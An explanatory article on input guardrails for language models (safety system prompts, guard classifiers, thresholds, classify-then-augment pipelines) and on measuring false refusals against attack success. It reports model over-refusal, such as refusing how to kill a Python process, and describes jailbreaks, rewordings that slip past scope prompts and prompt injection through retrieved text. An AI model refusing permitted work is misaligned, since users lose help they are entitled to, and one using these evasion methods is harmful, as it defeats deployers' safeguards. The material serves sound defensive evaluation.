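# Input guardrails and safety prompts for large language models, and how they compare with learned augmentation

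## What an input guardrail does to a request

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue and answer text. Companies build chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service agents on these models. Developers train the models to refuse requests for seriously harmful help, but the models still answer some harmful requests as written, and others after the user rewords them. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives help it was trained to refuse.

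An input guardrail acts on a request before the main model, the one that writes the answer, processes it. It can be as simple as a paragraph of safety instructions placed before every conversation, or it can use a second model that reads each request and determines what happens next. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) distinguish safeguards that make the model itself safer from those that monitor and control it in use. Input guardrails are the second kind and leave the main model unchanged.

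### The path from user to answer

Suppose a company, the deployer, runs a help assistant for programmers on a model it rents from a developer. When a user types a question, the deployer's software puts a system prompt ahead of it. This text, usually hidden from the user, sets the assistant's role, tone and limits. The part that concerns harm is the safety system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that the developer or deployer places ahead of every conversation.

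An input classifier, which many papers call a guard model or a moderation classifier, may then score the request for harm. It can be a separate model or a probe, a small function that computes the score from the main model's internal activity. Depending on the score, the software lets the request through or intervenes.

The main model then receives the system prompt and the user's text as one run of tokens, the words and pieces of words in which it reads and writes. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, writes this step as

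r = f_θ(s, u)

where s is the system prompt, u the user's text, r the response, and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. An input guardrail can change s, change u, or keep this particular f from running at all.

The formula doesn't give s priority over u. In Abdulkadir's set-up, both are in a single string, separated only by a short label. Models give system prompts extra weight because developers train them to. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes that company's version, a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions should apply. A safety system prompt therefore depends on the model to follow it, even though its purpose is to prevent that model's lapses.

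Last, an output check may screen the answer before the user sees it. It can catch harmful answers to harmless questions, which no input guardrail could. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

Commercial toolkits follow the same order. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, from the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, calls the checks "rails". Input rails accept, alter or reject the user's message, and a rejection stops all further processing. Otherwise, the system generates a reply, which output rails accept, alter or reject. In a sample set-up from NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, a Llama model with 70 billion weights writes the replies, and a content-safety model with 8 billion weights checks both requests and replies.

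### Why deployers work on the input

Retraining the main model is the obvious alternative, but many deployers can't do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale of access that starts with models users cannot interact with directly. Next come models available only through a particular application, then models that a deployer's code can query through an interface. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's examples, and some publish the weights for anyone to download. A deployer who can only send requests and receive answers controls the text going in and what happens to the text coming out, but can't change the model itself. Abdulkadir notes that even when deployers can access the weights, internal governance or infrastructure may prevent them from changing them.

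A separate classifier requires very little of the main model. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends WildGuard, an openly published classifier, for cases where the deployer can neither retrain nor inspect the protected model, and the same classifier can serve several applications. Speed probably matters too, since a new sentence in a system prompt takes effect with the next request, while a new round of training needs data, computing time and fresh tests of everything else the model does.

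Some deployers cannot use certain input guardrails. A soft prompt consists of trained vectors (lists of numbers) that enter the model in place of words, so a deployer cannot use one through an interface that accepts only text. If the model's weights are published, anyone who runs it on their own computer can leave the guardrail out.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier usually outputs a number. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on prompts and responses labelled by Meta's in-house testers. They used three quarters of the 13,997 examples for training and the rest for evaluation. The model's input has four parts: a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The first token of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability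 it assigns to that token is the score. If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories.

*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier that in one pass returns a safety verdict, along with any of 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies it detects. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* includes a "self check" that needs no special training because it prompts a language model to decide whether the input should go further.

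The threshold is the score above which the system acts. Once a deployer has picked a threshold t, two numbers describe how the classifier behaves on a set of labelled requests:

recall = harmful requests scoring above t ÷ all harmful requests

false-positive rate = harmless requests scoring above t ÷ all harmless requests

Lowering the threshold t can only raise these numbers or leave them unchanged. As the deployer catches more harmful requests, more harmless ones are caught too. Changing t only adjusts the balance between the two, but a better classifier can catch the same share of harmful requests while catching fewer harmless ones.

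The names of settings are a poor guide to how often a filter acts. Abdulkadir tested a "mild" filter that acts at a score of 0.5 and a "strict" one that acts at 0.8, so on the same scores the strict filter acts less often. It is also an output check, since it scores the request together with the answer. A threshold doesn't have to be a probability either. NVIDIA's sample settings for jailbreak detection include a cut-off of 1,845.65 on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

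### Two requests, four actions

Suppose one user asks "How do I kill a Python process?", an everyday programming question about stopping a running program, and another asks for instructions for making a weapon.

The question of how to kill a Python process has become a stock example of false refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request. Many papers call this over-refusal. In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pair "kill a Python process" with "kill a person" to test whether a model reacts to the meaning or to the verb. They also separate full refusals from partial ones, in which the model refuses and answers in the same reply. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) shows replies to the Python question from differently trained versions of one Llama 2 model. One version says it "cannot provide assistance with illegal or harmful activities". Another, trained to reflect on a request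 before replying, says the question is about programming and explains the "kill" command. Training accounts for the difference, so a false refusal can occur even when the deployer has added no guardrail.

A deployer can do four things with these requests.

#### Add the same text to every request

A safety prompt needs no classifier. The main model receives the Python question and the weapon request, each preceded by the same safety instructions, and makes every decision itself. If the instructions dwell on violence, the word "kill" alone may trigger a refusal. The weapon request may still succeed, particularly as a jailbreak, because the instructions are only more text in the model's input.

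*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies prompts that contain worked examples of how to handle a harmful request. Models refuse harmless questions too when the examples include a flat statement of refusal, but they answer the Python question properly when the examples give only the reasons for refusing.

#### Block flagged requests

Here, if the classifier's score is above the threshold, the user gets a stock refusal and the main model never runs. The main model therefore can't produce a harmful answer to the weapon request if the classifier flags it, but flagging the Python question causes a false refusal, even if the main model would have handled it well.

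If the classifier misses the weapon request, the main model receives it and may still refuse. The user gets a harmful answer only if the main model complies and any output check fails to catch it.

#### Alter flagged requests

An input guardrail can alter a request by removing text, adding text or rephrasing it. NVIDIA gives masking sensitive data and rephrasing as examples. For harmful requests, the most important alteration is adding safety instructions. A system that scores each request and adds instructions only to those it flags is a classify-then-augment pipeline. Some companies already use such pipelines in their products.

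A wrong flag now does less damage. The Python question reaches the main model with a warning attached, and a competent model can disregard the mistaken warning and explain how to stop the program. But the weapon request also reaches the main model, even when the classifier flags it correctly, and the model may answer it despite the warning.

A little algebra shows what has changed. Call the recall R and the false-positive rate F, and leave out any output check. Then

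share of harmful requests answered = R × b + (1 − R) × a

share of harmless requests refused = F × d + (1 − F) × c

where a is the share of unflagged harmful requests that the main model answers, b the share of flagged harmful requests that still get an answer, c the share of unflagged harmless requests that the main model refuses anyway, and d the share of flagged harmless requests that end in refusal. Blocking fixes b at 0 and d at 1. Adding instructions raises b in the hope of bringing d well down, and whether that is a good bargain depends on the main model as much as on the classifier. The value of a also needs care. Requests that slip past a classifier are not a random sample of harmful requests, and a wording that fools the classifier may well fool the main model too.

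A deployer can save time by running several input checks in parallel. However, NVIDIA warns that checks that change the request can interfere with one another and produce errors when run this way, and advises running them in sequence.

#### Send flagged requests to another model

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists blocking, routing, logging, escalation and additional review as actions an input classifier can support. Logging and review don't change the immediate reply, but routing replaces the model that writes it. Routing to another model, usually a less capable one, is called a fallback.

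A much weaker model can explain how to stop a program, so the user with the Python question loses almost nothing by this. A user with a hard debugging question would lose more, and might get a worse answer without being refused, which neither share in the algebra above measures. Both b and d now depend on the second model. That model may know too little to help with the weapon request, but it may also refuse less reliably than the main model would have, so a deployer has to test it as a separate target.

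### Learned augmentation

Augmentation adds text or trained vectors to a request so that the main model answers it more safely. In learned augmentation, the added material, or the rule that selects it, comes from training instead of being written by a person. The simplest example is a soft prompt. The main model first turns every token into a vector, and a soft prompt is a few extra vectors inserted at that point. Training adjusts these vectors, but not the model's own weights, until the model tends to refuse harmful examples and answer harmless ones. The vectors need not correspond to any words.

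A classify-then-augment pipeline qualifies as learned augmentation if a trained classifier picks which requests receive the added instructions, even if a person wrote those instructions. In a borderline case, Abdulkadir wrote four safety snippets by hand and used a standard optimisation program to choose which to switch on, together with one of three filter settings, from 48 possible combinations. The program scored each combination by a weighted sum in which successful malware and jailbreak requests counted for 0.4 each, and harmful-looking answers to harmless requests and delay for 0.1 each. The selection was automatic, but the program made it only once and applied the same combination to every request.

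Training can enter each of the four actions at a different place:

| Action | What a person usually writes or sets | What training can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same text to every request | The safety system prompt | A soft prompt, or wording found by automatic search |
| Block flagged requests | The harm categories, the threshold, the stock refusal | The classifier |
| Alter flagged requests | The added instructions, the masking rules | The classifier, a rewriting model, the added text or vectors, the choice among several instructions |
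| Send flagged requests to another model | The routing rule | The classifier, and further safety training for the second model |

"Augmentation" has another meaning in machine learning, and both meanings appear in papers on guardrails. Data augmentation adds to or varies the examples a model learns from. Inan and colleagues used it when training Llama Guard, before any user sent a request. They deleted some of the forbidden categories from the guidelines in a training example, and if they had deleted every category the example violated, they changed its label to "safe". This taught the classifier to apply only the categories in the guidelines it was given.

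Retrieval-augmented generation is more similar, because it does add text to a live request. The system fetches passages from the web or a company database and gives them to the main model as a source of facts. These passages can carry hostile instructions that someone planted in a document, so NVIDIA keeps a separate class of checks that can drop or alter a retrieved passage before the main model reads it.

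## Measuring missed harm and false refusals

To test a guardrail, a deployer needs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that are refused. Neither rate means much alone, since a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) ranked 32 models by how often they refused each kind of prompt, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order.

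### What goes into each set

The best way to estimate how often a guardrail will refuse harmless requests is to test it on ordinary requests from the deployer's own users. Most of these don't resemble harmful requests, so a thousand might produce only one or two false refusals, too few to compare two guardrails. For that comparison, the deployer also needs harmless requests that look harmful. To measure missed harm, the deployer needs both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, because a guardrail can stop one kind and miss the other.

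Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest, their test of false refusal, by hand. Its 250 safe prompts come in ten types of 25, including violence in video games, historical events, the private details of fictional characters, and words with a second, harmless meaning. They made small edits to these prompts to create 200 unsafe counterparts. Every prompt is a single question in English, so XSTest doesn't cover longer conversations. Röttger and colleagues warn that the test can reveal specific weaknesses but can't establish general strength. It has also become too easy. According to Cui and colleagues, Llama-3-70b answered nearly all 250 safe prompts properly but refused 37.7% of the hardest prompts in their own test.

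Cui and colleagues wanted far more prompts than people could write, so they used Mixtral 8x7B, an openly published model with few safety restrictions. It generated 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each into five that should be harmless but still look suspicious. They kept the rewrites that a majority of three other models judged safe, plus any rejected ones that drew a safe answer from a model without safety moderation. The resulting benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones. A subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

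Some of the 80,000 must be harmful after all. Cui and colleagues work through a case in which 100 of every 1,000 rewrites are harmful, which they say is more than the real number. The judges wrongly pass 16% of the harmful rewrites and correctly pass 96% of the harmless ones, so the harmful share of what remains is

16 ÷ (864 + 16) = 1.8%

That is tolerable for the full set but may not be for the hard subset. Cui and colleagues chose the subset's prompts because models refused them, and models presumably refuse harmful prompts more readily than harmless ones, so some of those refusals may have been correct. This selection also raises every model's score, and Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use.

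In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built WildGuardMix to train and test a classifier that judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether a response is a refusal. The training set has 86,759 items, most of them written by models. Three annotators labelled each of the 1,725 prompt-response pairs in the test set, and the majority label was used. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a response was. With labels this uncertain, a lead of a point or so for one classifier over another probably means nothing. Rao and colleagues also caution that a classifier built around a different definition of harm may do worse on their test for that reason alone. A deployer whose rules differ should relabel the prompts.

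Only 1,888 of the training prompts came from real chats, and OpenAI's moderation tool, which did very badly on WildGuardMix's own test prompts, labeled them. Even so, when Rao and colleagues trained the classifier without the real prompts, its score on ToxicChat, a test made of real user prompts, fell by 10.3 points out of 100. That is a good reason for deployers to collect real requests and not rely on synthetic ones.

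*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, which includes harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The other harmless sets mostly leave these out. WildJailbreak has 262,000 synthetic prompts with responses, mainly for training, and covers both harmful and harmless prompts, each in plain and jailbreak styles. A separate test set has 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all in jailbreak style.

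A model trained only on the harmful parts of WildJailbreak refused 54.4% of the 250 harmless prompts, while a model trained on all four parts refused 1.6%. On XSTest's safe prompts, the same two models refused 10.0% and 8.8%, so a deployer who tested only with XSTest would have seen little difference between them.

WildJailbreak's training and test prompts came from the same process, so a guardrail trained on its training set has an advantage on its test set. Rao and colleagues also used that process for their jailbreak-style prompts, which gives their classifier a similar advantage on WildJailbreak.

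### Scoring the answers

When a guardrail blocks requests, the deployer can count the blocks, but when the main model still answers, someone has to decide whether each answer is a refusal and, separately, whether it is harmful. Rao and colleagues point out that a harm classifier cannot count false refusals, because a reply to the question about killing a Python process is harmless whether the model helps or refuses.

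Röttger and colleagues read every answer themselves, with two annotators per prompt, and then tried two cheaper methods on the same answers. Phrase matching counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with words such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The other method gives the answer to a judge model, here GPT-4, with instructions for classifying it. The results for three of their test runs show how far apart the methods can be:

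| Share of prompts refused, fully or partly | Read by hand | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt, safe prompts | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4, safe prompts | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety system prompt, unsafe prompts | 96.5% | 67.0% | 68.5% |

Phrase matching missed many of Llama 2's refusals and overcounted GPT-4's. It wrongly counted an answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". It also suggested that Mistral answered a third of the unsafe prompts, when the model fully answered 7 out of 200. These errors did not change the order of the five systems Röttger and colleagues compared, but they could distort a test of a guardrail, since added instructions may change how a model phrases its refusals as well as how often it refuses.

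The judge model missed most partial refusals. It also refused to classify 11 of the worst answers from Mistral's unguarded model, and the authors counted those answers as full compliance.

Later results for judge models are better. Rao and colleagues measured how well different methods detect refusals, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are right). On answers to XSTest prompts, a January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 98.1 and phrase matching scored 71.0. On WildGuardMix's test, GPT-4 scored 92.4, a classifier trained to detect refusals scored 88.6, and phrase matching scored 66.3.

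Cui and colleagues nevertheless used phrase matching for their 80,000 prompts, after finding that its refusal rates differed from GPT-4's by only 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. Both findings can be true because missed refusals and false matches cancel out in a total, so the rate can be about right even when many individual labels are wrong.

Judging harm is harder than spotting a refusal. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human votes on 500 items and found that they agreed on 95% of refusals but only 82% of judgements of harm. Attack success rates therefore tend to use less reliable labels than false-refusal rates. The easiest safeguard is to read a few hundred answers by hand, with the guardrail on and off, and check whether the automated judge makes the same errors in both conditions.

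### When harmful requests are rare

Test sets contain far more harm than ordinary traffic does. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and its input classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Then

harmful requests flagged = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

harmless requests flagged = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

share of flags that are right = 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

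More than nine in ten flagged requests are harmless. Raising recall to 100% would increase the share of correct flags to only 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would increase it to 49%.

On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, 99% of the same classifier's flags are right. Its F1 is 97 on that test set but 16 on the service's traffic. A deployer should therefore look for recall and the false-positive rate in a paper, because precision and F1 depend on the mix of requests in that paper's test set.

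### Low false-positive rates and weak classifiers

Choosing the classifier with the fewest false positives can be a mistake, even though false positives dominate when harm is rare. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *HE-Guardrail*, where they ran three published classifiers on encrypted requests so that the server never saw the text. The encryption barely matters here, because the decisions matched those on unencrypted text in 99.7% of cases.

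One of the classifiers was a later, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard. The other two use the main model's internals. GradSafe computes how training the main model to comply with a request would change its weights, and compares those changes with the changes for known unsafe requests. JBShield compares the model's internal activity with patterns typical of harmful requests and of jailbreaks.

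The harmless requests were 805 general instructions from the AlpacaEval collection and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench. The attacks were 2,215 jailbreak prompts or conversations in six families, and the last two columns of the table below show the average of the six family rates.

| Guardrail | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks let through | Attacks that obtained a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
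| None | 0% | 100% | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard | 1.83% | 38.7% | 7.1% |
| GradSafe | 0.17% | 62.3% | 10.8% |
| JBShield | 0.06% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

JBShield has the best first-column result of the three classifiers, with one false flag compared with Llama Guard's 33. But it let through 77% of the attacks, and in all six attack families the share that obtained a harmful answer was the same as with no guardrail. The main model would therefore have refused the other 23% even without JBShield. Min and colleagues attribute the low false-positive rates of JBShield and GradSafe to more permissive detection rules.

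Comparing recall would be fairer if the thresholds were adjusted so that all three classifiers flagged the same share of harmless requests. Min and colleagues tested each classifier at one setting, so their table can't show which would then have the highest recall.

The averages also combine very different results. Llama Guard let through 3.0% of one family of machine-optimised prompts and 98.5% of the attacks that spread a request over several turns of conversation. Each family counts equally in the average, though they range from 100 to 1,000 attacks. When all the attacks are pooled, Llama Guard let through about half of them. A recall figure depends on the mix of harmful requests in the test, and an attacker can choose a different mix.

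### Putting an interval on a small rate

JBShield's 0.06% rate comes from one flagged request out of 1,805. Another 1,805 requests of the same kind might well have produced no flags, or three. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated 100 times and a range calculated each time, about 95 of the ranges would contain the true rate.

The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down when p, the measured rate, is very small. For JBShield it gives a range from −0.05% to 0.16%, and a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this:

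(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of requests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives 1.3% to 2.6% for Llama Guard, 0.06% to 0.49% for GradSafe and 0.01% to 0.31% for JBShield. Llama Guard clearly flags more harmless requests than the other two. GradSafe and JBShield differ by two requests, which is far too little to rank them. Applied to the million requests above, JBShield's interval runs from about 100 false flags to about 3,100.

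If a guardrail flags none of n harmless requests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate p is about 3/n, because the chance of seeing no flags, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% at that rate. JBShield flagged none of the 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, so its true rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.3%. For a guardrail that flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the rate could be as high as 1.2%. To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a deployer needs about 3,000 harmless requests with no flags.

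These formulas assume that each request is a separate draw, but testing many rewordings of the same request breaks that assumption. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026), an exploratory study of two older OpenAI models, took harmful prompts that the models had refused and reworded each one 25 times. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of 1,625 rewordings. If its failures had been spread randomly, about two thirds of the 65 original prompts would have had at least one rewording that GPT-4o failed to refuse. Only 27.7% did, because the failures clustered on certain prompts.

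The 1,625 results therefore hold much less information than results from 1,625 unrelated prompts would, and an interval calculated as if they were unrelated is too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole groups of rewordings when estimating the interval. Rewordings are still worth testing, since more than a quarter of the prompts that passed a single test later failed when reworded. Some of those failures may be mild, however, because some rewordings asked only for a general or restricted account.

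An interval does not correct for an unsuitable test set. The interval for JBShield covers sampling variation among prompts like those in AlpacaEval and OR-Bench, but a deployer's users may ask quite different things.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

The public sets above test every guardrail on the same fixed list of requests, which makes results repeatable. This works well for measuring false refusals, because harmless users have no reason to search for wordings that trigger a guardrail. Attackers, however, do search for wordings that get past it, so a fixed harmful set underestimates missed harm, especially once the set is public and developers can train on it. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes many existing safety benchmarks as either contaminated in this way or saturated, meaning that models already score near the top.

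In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach a model through text it reads.

The result of an adaptive attack depends on both the guardrail and the attacker's effort. A successful attack proves that the guardrail has a weakness, but after a failed attack, another attacker or more attempts might still find one. Two adaptive results are comparable only if the attackers had similar resources, so a useful report states the number of attempts and whether the attacker could see the classifier's scores or the added instructions. If the deployer changes the guardrail to stop a successful attack, they need to rerun the harmless set, since the change may have added false refusals.

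## Writing a safety system prompt

Whoever writes a safety system prompt must decide what it says, where to place it relative to the user's text, and whether to include examples of good answers. Each choice can change how often the model refuses both harmful and harmless requests, but many published tests report results only for harmful ones.

### General values

Meta released its Llama 2 chat models in 2023 with a default system prompt, which is reprinted in *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public set of jailbreak tests. The prompt describes the model as "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and prohibits content that is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The rest covers bias, tone, nonsensical questions and false information. Nothing in the prompt helps the model decide whether a particular request is harmful.

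Röttger and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on XSTest's safe prompts with and without its default system prompt. Removing the system prompt roughly halved false refusals, from 59.6% to 29.6% including partial refusals, and cut full refusals from 38% to 14%. The model did worst on prompts that used violent words in a safe setting, such as a video game. It fully refused 96% of these with the system prompt and 60% without it. Llama 2's developers removed the default system prompt after an early version of these results and other criticism.

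Meta's researchers had already run into a similar problem in training. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, describes context distillation, in which developers put a safety prompt before a request, collect the model's answer, and then train the model to give that answer without the prompt. This improved bad answers to harmful requests but made some good answers vaguer, because they focused on generic concerns. On harmless requests, it could cause more false refusals. Meta therefore used it only on harmful requests, and only when a separate model scored the new answer higher. The default system prompt was added to every conversation without any such filter.

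Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, refused almost nothing. After Röttger and colleagues reported unsafe answers from it, the company offered an optional guardrail prompt. Mistral's *Safe Prompt*, a page in its developer documentation, describes a setting that puts four sentences before the conversation, beginning "Always assist with care, respect, and truth". According to the page, Mistral's models declined every question in a set of adversarial prompts when this setting was on. The page doesn't give the number of questions, so the result is hard to interpret. If there were 30, for example, the true failure rate could still be about 10%.

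Röttger and colleagues also tested Mistral's guardrail prompt on harmless requests. With the prompt, full and partial refusals rose from 1.6% to 18.8%. For example, the model refused to help a director blow up a fake hospital in a film. These extra refusals may be acceptable, since without the prompt the model complied with even the most unsafe requests.

Mistral now labels the setting deprecated and recommends Custom Guardrails instead, which let a deployer set moderation categories and thresholds in each request. Meta's advice seems to have changed as well. *Suggested System Prompt*, a third-party copy of guidance for Llama 4, recommends a system prompt to *reduce* false refusals and "preachy" language.

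### Named prohibitions and the scope of the task

Anthropic gives deployers more specific sample prompts. One, for a financial adviser, lists insider trading and market manipulation as things to refuse. Another, for an invented company, attaches a rule to each value and supplies the exact sentence the model should use when it refuses. A fixed sentence lets the deployer count refusals by searching for it, although the model may not always use it.

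Some evidence suggests that specific wording helps. Meta's researchers compared a generic safety prompt with one that named the type of harm in the request and gave a template for answering it. The generic prompt raised their safety model's scores, and the tailored prompt raised them further. However, human annotators had already labelled each request by type of harm. In a live service, a classifier would have to do that first.

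A prompt can also confine the model to a task. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) built 21 assistants for jobs such as booking medical appointments. Each system prompt set out the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't answer, a fallback reply and some examples. Each assistant then received questions within its job, multiple-choice questions on other subjects, and the same off-topic questions reworded to sound like part of the job. In one example, the appointment assistant refuses a fractions exercise but answers it when the user presents it as a transaction in a compliance audit.

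Llama 3.3 70B refused 69.7% of the plain off-topic questions but only 4.2% of the disguised ones. This shows that a long, explicit prompt can fail when a user rewords a request. The test doesn't measure how often models miss harmful requests, because most of its questions are harmless. Some models did far better. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both kinds while accepting 99.8% of the questions within its job.

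### Before the user's text, after it, or both

The prompts from Meta and Mistral go before the user's text. Lei and colleagues suspected that an off-topic question just before the answer weakens the effect of earlier instructions, so they added a reminder after each question, which begins "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt". In a second version, they asked the model to reduce the question to its shortest form and then respond.

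The paper reports that the first reminder raised Llama 3.3 by 41% and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 by 27%. These are percentage points on a combined score, not increases in refusals:

score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

where A is the share of in-scope questions the model accepts and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. Llama's score went from 53.9 to 95.0 and Qwen's from 65.1 to 91.9. Llama lost very little for this. It refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and its acceptance of in-scope questions slipped from 99.6% to 98.3%.

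The same sentence made other models accept far fewer in-scope questions. Acceptance fell from 73.7% to 37.1% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and from 96.7% to 56.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and both models' combined scores also fell. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model improved in English, but in Chinese it accepted only 30.5% of in-scope questions, down from 75.4%. The wording may be partly responsible, since "the above text" includes the user's question.

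Long conversations are another reason to repeat instructions. In a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 68.9% of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 2.8% after it had answered one.

The self-reminder, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts instructions not to produce harmful content both before and after the user's text. It reduced attack success in later tests, but much less on some models than on others.

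### Ranking safety above helpfulness

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argue that a self-reminder stresses safety without specifying what the model should do when safety and helpfulness conflict. Their prompt, called goal prioritisation, states that safety comes first and gives two worked examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal. In each example, the model checks in a short passage of "internal thoughts" whether answering would break the rule, then gives its final response. The deployer can hide the thoughts from the user.

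They combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions to make 1,000 test requests. They measured general helpfulness separately, using win rates on VicunaEval, a set of ordinary questions. A higher win rate means better answers. The table shows five of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation | Win rate: no defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
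|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% | 96.3% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% | 72.5% | 73.8% | 50.0% |
| Vicuna 33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 82.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 83.8% | 77.5% | 63.8% |

Goal prioritisation beat the self-reminder on every model, but it greatly reduced the small models' performance. Vicuna 7B's win rate fell by 22.5 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to a third of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are easier to steer because they follow instructions better. An adaptive attack raised the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 3.6% to 7.8%.

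The lowest figures are imprecise because the model that judged the answers was only about 96% accurate. The win rates are also not a substitute for measuring false refusals, since few ordinary questions resemble harmful ones.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu et al., 2026) studies harmless requests that seem harmful. A preliminary test on Qwen3-8B used four system prompts, ranging from putting helpfulness first, through balancing it with safety, to putting safety first. The fourth was the request in the paper's title. The prompts that emphasised safety led to more false refusals on three test sets, although even the fourth didn't make the model refuse everything.

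In one example from Qi and colleagues, about killing in a video game, the model gave a 60.8% probability to starting its reply with "I", the beginning of a refusal, and 0.41% to starting with "Sure". It could still have answered, and changing the system prompt shifts these probabilities. The preliminary test left out harmful requests, so it can't show whether the extra refusals came with any improvement in safety. A ranking such as "safety over helpfulness" may well increase both safety and unnecessary refusals, and Zhang and colleagues' harmless example may reduce those refusals, but neither paper tests this.

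### Examples in the prompt

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) proposes a defence made entirely of examples. The developer collects harmful requests, puts them to a safety-trained model in plain form, and saves its refusals. These pairs then go ahead of the user's request, so the model receives

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x

where each xᵢ is a harmful request, yᵢ is its refusal and x is the new request. The hope is that the model continues the pattern even when x is a jailbreak. Every example is a refusal, though, so the pattern is also there for a harmless x to fall into. As *Refuse without Refusal* found, flat refusals in examples can spread to harmless questions.

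Whether examples help may depend on the instructions around them. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a role prompt, which begins "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", with a task prompt, which begins "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses". They applied six kinds of jailbreak to 520 harmful requests. Averaged over five models, 75.5% of answers were safe with no prompt, 94.9% with the role prompt and 91.1% with the task prompt.

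They then added three examples, either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. The table gives the change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Role prompt + ordinary examples | Role prompt + refusals | Task prompt + ordinary examples | Task prompt + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
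| Llama 2 7B | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answers | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Average of the five | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |

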